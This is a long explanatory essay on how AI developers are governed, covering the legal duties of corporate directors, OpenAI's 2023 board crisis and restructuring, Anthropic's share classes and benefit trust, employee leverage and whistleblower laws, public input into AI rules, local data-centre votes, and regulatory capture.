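Most large American businesses are ordinary Delaware companies, whose directors owe two main duties to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before making a decision (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). If they do both, courts rarely overrule their decisions. A board can therefore spend heavily on safety tests as long as it can plausibly argue that accidents would hurt the business.

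A board's decision is harder to defend in court if the board admits to giving up profit for the public good. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, had adopted against eBay, a minority owner. They said it protected the site's community culture, but the judge held that a for-profit company could not openly pursue a goal other than its shareholders' financial benefit.

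Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this purpose.

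Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight the directors of a public benefit corporation must give each interest. Courts generally uphold a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. The public benefit form therefore allows directors to be cautious but almost never requires them to be. A board that delayed a model by six months for safety, at a cost of $10 billion, would probably win in court, and so would a board that released the same model on time.

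Only shareholders, most of whom bought their shares to make money, can sue to enforce the balance. They must own 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. At the $1.3 trillion value the company reached on its first day of trading, 2% would cost $26 billion, but about 20,600 shares are now enough to sue. People injured by a model and state officials have no right to sue under this rule.

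### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase investors' profits.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, the main investor, soon offered to hire both men and any employee who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them owned equity, and a planned share sale would have valued the company at over $80 billion. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his removal, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

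The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company's value lay in researchers who could leave and models that ran on Microsoft's computers. Once nine in ten employees were threatening to leave, the board had to choose between taking Altman back and running a company with almost no staff. The directors had also weakened their own position by giving the public no specific example of what Altman had done and by not preparing the staff or Microsoft for the decision.

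The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors dismissed a person and no release was at stake. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. But Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the company's safety mission required it.

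Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, argue from the crisis that directors who guard a mission can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and staff with equity want it to grow. Fried and Reiter argue that because these directors answer to nobody and are not rewarded for good judgment, they may hurt investors and set back their own cause at the same time. At OpenAI, the investors nearly lost everything, Altman returned in a stronger position, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start competitors.

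The paper's other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power over the brand's "social mission". In 2021 that board announced that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. The dispute that followed cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the board's wishes.

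Two failures are a small sample, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked quietly for two decades. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The comparison is still useful because both boards had the authority to make a decision but did not control what happened next.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

Because OpenAI began as a charity, public officials can enforce its purpose, which they can't do for an ordinary company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

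OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the business's directors and can remove them at any time. It also received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft, employees and other investors got the rest.

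The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the business's board.
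- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The first condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, because it forbids directors from trading off safety against profit. Its weakness is that when the restructuring closed, every foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the board of the business. The foundation can dismiss the business's directors, but its board would mostly have been dismissing its own members. Two outsiders can raise difficult questions, but the others can outvote them.

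The conditions also did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in nine months later. Press reports of Bonta's lawsuit over the break-in mention no claim based on the terms he had negotiated, so those terms have not yet been publicly tested.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, donated about $38 million to it and now runs a competitor, sued to undo more of the restructuring. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left the new structure in place without settling whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

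The next pressure on the structure may come from the stock market. OpenAI expects to list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Fried told Fortune (2026) that if investors objected to the foundation's power, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. They could refuse, which is an advantage of having a party to the agreement from outside the company. But both are elected and would not want to be blamed for a failed listing.

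### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). His answer was good news for investors but less reassuring for anyone counting on the board to overrule a chief executive.

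Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created in 2023. Most trusts benefit particular people, but this one exists to serve a purpose, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Its trustees can have no financial interest in the company. In late October 2026 it had four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
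- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The fifth seat was empty. The trustees choose their own successors.

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust. A later draft added a special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The final structure has five classes of share, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail.

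| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, always 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified protections | No |
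| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding together the founders' 50.1% and the trust's board majority, which are separate powers. The trust has no say in most shareholder votes, and the founders can't use their special share to choose the trust's directors. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can influence a decision about Claude only by choosing and advising the directors who supervise the managers.

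Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust can elect most of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. The White House Accord relies on committees of independent directors, so investors may want to check how Anthropic uses this exemption.

### A shareholder proposal and a dismissal

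Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic publish the trust's founding agreement, and 80% of Class A votes support the idea. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If four of the seven are against the proposal, the whole share votes no, and total support is only

0.80 × 49.9% ≈ 39.9%

The proposal fails. If one of those four founders changes sides, the same share votes yes, and support rises to about 90%. If the founders can't reach a majority, perhaps because one abstains and the others split three to three, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the proposal passes with 80%. A single founder can therefore decide the result against the wishes of most other shareholders. Even if it passed, a proposal of this kind would normally be only advice to the board.

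The public also has less than the full 49.9%, because the founders own Class A shares too. They hold about 1.7 billion between them, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is more than the 980 million shares Anthropic sold in the offering.

Only the Class T share counts in a vote to remove a director whom the trust appointed, so every Class A holder and all seven founders could vote for removal without effect. The general vote decides whether to remove any other director. Dario Amodei, who has one of the seven founders' votes, would keep his board seat by 50.1% to 49.9% if four founders supported him and every Class A holder voted to remove him.

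The board has the power to remove Amodei as chief executive. The trust's appointees could do this alone if they filled all four of their seats on the seven-member board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that they became a majority only on 14 April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down in May, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. The trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

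Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He plainly would have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tie would leave him in office anyway. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat. They left it empty for at least four months, in the year Anthropic prepared the largest stock market listing in history, which suggests they were in no hurry to use their power.

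### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's position depends on how hard it is to abolish. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other share classes agreed. But the trust agreement let a supermajority of shareholders change or end the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision that Anthropic calls a "failsafe" and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic had not published the full terms, and loops called on it to release both the trust agreement and a related voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

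The founders' new share changed who could assemble such a majority. Outside investors can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, so if the failsafe counts general votes, they can't use it without the founders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees, who vote through their Class E shares. His reading implies that the founders can't overrule the trust alone, which would make the employees its most important protection against them.

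That protection would be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Amodei because he wanted to release a model they considered dangerous. Employees with valuable shares, many of whom admire him, would have to choose between their chief executive and four trustees they hardly know. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote but still decided the outcome by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and would also have a vote.

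The trust is more likely to succeed in a dispute that splits the founders or the staff. It also receives advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so its directors could object beforehand. Sceptics have long suspected that the trust has less power than it appears to. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such an agreement could easily leave trustees with no practical power, even if its drafters didn't intend that. The appointment of a board majority in April partly answered this concern, but the conditions of the failsafe matter just as much.

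The founders' share has no fixed end date, but it disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust would then have the most power in Anthropic's governance, since its own share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. None of the four trustees is an AI researcher.

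### Founder control at Meta, SpaceX and Google

Mark Zuckerberg has more personal power over Meta than any Anthropic founder has over Anthropic. He controls about 60.6% of the votes with 13.4% of the shares, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Meta has no stated public purpose and no trust, so his majority in effect lets him choose the whole board.

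In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money for AI without diluting Mark Zuckerberg's voting power. A committee of directors proposed that his extra votes end if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. Zuckerberg said he would not support any such limit, and the committee went ahead without one. It had little choice, because he had also said he would oppose any large share sale that reduced his control.

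Shareholders, including union pension funds, sued Zuckerberg and the directors within a week, arguing that the plan would let him sell billions of dollars of shares and keep his power (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial that begins on 19 April 2027. The delay also holds up a planned $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. A private lawsuit has slowed one developer's fundraising more than any AI safety law has. But the court will consider whether the plan is fair to shareholders, and nobody in the case represents the people who use or are affected by Meta's models.

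Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts that listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people. SpaceX is a Texas company, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. For a company worth over a trillion dollars, a 3% stake is at least $30 billion, whereas an Anthropic investor needs $2 million of shares to bring a public benefit claim.

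Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet, although neither has been its chief executive since 2019. Google pioneered the kind of non-voting share that Meta now wants. It announced the plan in 2012, settled a shareholder lawsuit over it, and later owed holders of the new shares $522 million because those shares traded for less than the voting ones. Investors evidently valued voting rights even though the founders could outvote them.

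DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, lacked the shareholder votes to protect its mission. It spent years asking for a separate legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its most powerful systems. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind became part of its ordinary business.

### Protection from investors or from everyone

The founders defend such structures by pointing out that someone has to control the company. If each Anthropic share carried one vote, Amazon and Google, which are also its suppliers and competitors, would together have about 28%. Most of the other votes would belong to funds that manage other people's savings and have a duty to seek returns. Those investors would have little reason to accept a long delay to a profitable model. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure",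 according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that they would generally be unable to affect the result of any vote, but demand was still so high that about half of the institutions that applied got no shares. The offering also weakened investors' other source of influence, the power to refuse the company more money. Anthropic now has about $230 billion in cash and has indicated that it probably won't need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future. Much of the commercial pressure on it will now come from having to pay for its enormous computing contracts.

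The same facts support the case against. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic and have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Once they have, they will have roughly

10% × 0.20 = 2%

of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. A decision that destroyed $100 billion of its value would cost them about $2 billion. That makes it cheaper for them to give up profit for safety, as they intend. It also makes their mistakes cheaper for them, and it works equally well for a founder whose idea of the mission has become eccentric or self-serving. Several of the founders are also the managers whom the board is supposed to supervise.

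Fried and Reiter describe guardians as "agents without principals", people who act for humanity but are not accountable to any part of it. The description fits Anthropic's trustees best, since they choose their own successors. It applies less to OpenAI, where two elected officials can go to court over the foundation's duties. That outside enforcement makes OpenAI's structure stronger on paper, even though its safety committee is closer to management than Anthropic's trustees are.

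The record so far better supports the fear that guardians will do too little. When Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, no trustee or director publicly objected. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so this was not a full test of their power. If the trustees privately secured concessions in return, the public can't credit them or judge whether the bargain was good.

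Anthropic could address some of these problems without giving investors more power. It could publish every agreement that governs the trust and require the trustees to explain publicly how they assessed each major change to its safety policy. It could also sign a contract that lets a state attorney general enforce its public purpose, as OpenAI was required to do. The founders would lose some freedom, but the public would no longer have to rely entirely on their character.

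Even a well-designed trust would restrain only one company. Fried and Reiter expect few other companies to adopt guardians voluntarily, and warn that if one developer gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, a competitor without guardians will take it. Zuckerberg has refused even a rule that would end his special voting rights when he dies.

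## Employees, whistleblowers and the public

OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. Few workforces have that much power over their employer. Members of the public have much less influence over how a company trains its models, but they have become effective at blocking the construction of its data centers.

### Why staff have leverage, and what weakens it

Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and developers compete to hire them. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave Anthropic and immediately start at OpenAI. Employees also see problems that outsiders don't, such as a worrying test result that a manager ignored, and can report them before a model is released.

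Employees' pay often discourages them from challenging their company. Much of it comes as shares that they receive over several years, so anyone who resigns early loses the rest. Delaying a product for safety may also lower the value of the shares they keep. A stock market listing like Anthropic's reduces this pressure somewhat, because employees who can sell their shares can afford to quit.

In the long run, AI may reduce employees' leverage more than anything else. A researchers' strike does little harm to a company if its AI agents can continue most of the research. METR's study of Anthropic's research suggests that this shift has begun.

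### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deals

Google's staff won their clearest victory in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to pursue weapons or surveillance technology, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Other companies took over the work, so the protest did not change what the military did. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition in AI.

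Staff again tried to limit government use of AI after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal.

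In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Google confirmed a classified deal the next day. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but The Next Web considers this wording advisory. Google also can't see how the Pentagon uses the model on classified networks.

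Money probably explains much of the difference between 2018 and 2026. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, so Google gave up little to satisfy its staff. By 2026 a refusal could have cost it far more, as Anthropic had just discovered. Employees also told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining position. They may still have some influence over work that clearly involves weapons. In February Google left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

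Some of Google DeepMind's British staff want more permanent leverage through union recognition. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 people. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google replied that its staff as a whole had not voted. British law can force an employer to recognise a union, but compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss military contracts.

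### A petition that the bosses signed

Employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

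Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aims in a statement that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so it was hardly a revolt by employees. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. That made the letter easy to sign, but the letter still showed executives that many of their best researchers would accept a slower pace.

Its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September the heads of the largest developers were calling for a slowdown themselves.

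Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month may have reached more politicians than the letter did. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, describes growing alarm after he said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senators were then negotiating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Coxon didn't start those talks, and they had produced no law by early December.

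### The terms OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until 2024, a public resignation like Coxon's could have been very expensive at OpenAI. That May, the news site Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

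Within days of the report, OpenAI removed the terms, released most former employees from their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Publicity worked quickly in this case, partly because the company needed to keep recruiting, and recruits would care about the terms they would face when they left.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that they accused AI companies of retaliating against staff who spoke out. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved no illegal act.

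### How SB 53 protects a whistleblower

California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. Suppose an engineer on a large developer's safety team learns that managers have ignored evidence that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The protection works in four steps.

The act gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer clearly qualifies. A computer security expert might too, because the whistleblower rules count a theft of model weights as such an incident if it causes a loss of property. Courts have not yet settled how far the category extends.

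California's SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong. Other employees can also report breaches of SB 53, under the state's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

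Under the act, an employee may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it. The act doesn't list journalists. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with a director whom the employee has accused.

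According to the statute's text on FindLaw, an employee who is fired after making a report must first show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A list of planned layoffs from before her report might be enough, but a manager's complaint afterwards that she was "not a team player" probably would not. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and recover her legal fees if she wins.

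SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it generally excludes outside evaluators, as well as contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. The METR staff inside Anthropic therefore can't rely on it. The act's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured is also strange for whistleblowing. An engineer who expects 40 deaths would be protected only if they reported a breach of some law, whereas New York protects employees who report a danger to even one person.

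The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which Anthropic would earn in about five seconds at its third-quarter rate. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat. The anonymous channel accepts any report made in "good faith", but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause". An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified her and retaliated.

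Even a successful report may not lead to any action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger that breaks no law, and the Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to change what it does. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, who supported an early draft of the bill, complained to the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain staff and certain threats.

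### Protection in Europe and the bill in Congress

| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, with wider rights for those who handle critical risks | Employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants, and relatives at risk of retaliation | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the act, and some catastrophic dangers | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial dangers |
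| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending |

The EU directive covers more people than SB 53 and gives more protection for going public. A whistleblower can sometimes go to the press, for instance if officials don't act in time or the danger is imminent. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for reports about the AI Act. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, not of dangers in general, and it works through the national laws of EU countries. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but if she were fired for it, she would probably have to rely on American law to get her job back.

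The American bill would come closest to what the thirteen letter-writers wanted. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department failed to act, sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Congress.wiki. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights, which matters because severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from talking even to Congress, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

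Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Asking the public to write the rules

People outside a company have occasionally helped write its rules. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who voted alike, which let the researchers look for principles that had support across groups.

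Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. A small test model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and maths. Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI ran a similar survey of more than 1,000 people in 2025 and changed some of its rules for ChatGPT. Both companies chose which suggestions to accept.

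Governments have used citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Belgium brought together 60 people over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI policy in Europe. They gave their report to the government, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could influence only what came afterwards. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because parliament took up its recommendation and put the question to a binding referendum in 2018. The Belgian panel came with no comparable commitment.

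Civil-society groups can also take part in standards bodies, which turn broad legal duties into technical requirements. Consumer groups and trade unions may comment on the European standards for the AI Act, but national standards organisations cast the votes. Drafting also takes years of meetings, and a small charity often can't pay an engineer to attend them as a large company can.

### Data centres and the ballot box

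Americans have a much more direct say over data centres. In a Gallup poll cited in Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026), more than 70% opposed building one in their area, a higher share than opposed a nuclear power plant. A Heatmap poll in August put opposition at 75%, after an even split a year earlier. When Pew asked about comfort instead of opposition, six in ten said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre nearby.

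These polls measure worries about electricity bills, water and noise as well as AI. The midterm exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it can't show how many people based their vote on the dangers of the models themselves.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count a few more measures. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, a common threshold. A planned Ohio project that will power OpenAI is 320 times that size.

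Local officials were already stopping data center projects before the election. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven projects and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion.

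Heatmap's estimate for the same quarter was about twice as high, at $130 billion, and its total for the first nine months of 2026 was $260 billion, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Heatmap's total cannot be treated as a share of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on AI and data centres in 2026, because a project's cost can be spread over several years and a company that loses one site may build on another.

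Residents' opposition doesn't always stop a data centre. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reports. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead despite the November votes, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). State law often protects approvals a developer already has. Delays also have other causes, including a shortage of electricity.

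Local permitting decisions are one of the few constraints that have physically stopped AI companies from doing something they wanted to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts see the accumulation of these decisions as a bigger limit on construction than federal policy. A town council needs no technical expertise to refuse a building permit, and the company can't start work while it disputes what the rule means.

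This local check is limited, however, because a council can restrict how much computing power a company builds in one place but can't control which models run there or how carefully staff test them. Refusals may also help the companies that already have the most capacity, because fewer new sites make existing ones more valuable. If developers respond by building abroad, American regulators could lose some of the power they now have over data centres, which can't be moved.

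The November vote may matter more for the officials it put in office. Democrats won attorney general posts in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, and many of the party's candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance. A state attorney general, unlike a town council, can demand a developer's internal documents and take the developer to court.

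## How companies shape the rules that bind them

Two political groups that get much of their money from AI companies, their executives and their investors also spent at least $117 million together on the November elections. One wanted stricter AI rules and the other wanted lighter ones.

Developers may influence rules more through their expertise than through their money. Officials writing a rule about stolen model weights, for example, need to know how a theft could happen and what a thief could do next, and many of the people who know work for the developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies for expertise, but those companies have a stake in what the policymakers decide. Legislators may write a rule that doesn't work if they shut developers out, but relying on developers may lead them to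 write one that requires very little of the companies.

### What counts as regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline into the market since 1938. In Stigler's version of capture, established companies want strict rules because the rules keep competitors out.

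Daniel Carpenter and David Moss broadened the idea in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This includes weakening a rule or stopping officials from enforcing it. To prove capture, an investigator has to establish what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and produce evidence that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it.

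A company's support for a rule therefore proves little by itself. In August 2026, OpenAI lobbied California to extend SB 53 to models still in testing, a change that would have covered OpenAI's own worst known incident. Legislators can also write bad laws without industry influence.

The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Almost everyone mentioned preventing harm, but some also wanted innovation or legal certainty, which can be reasons for lighter rules.

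### What the experts were worried about

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

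| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies decide which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
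| Status | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies sponsor coverage or cultivate journalists | 7 |

The laws that followed are a clear example of agenda-setting. They made safety frameworks compulsory, which may have been a good idea, but legislators started from a format that Anthropic had introduced and in which companies set their own limits.

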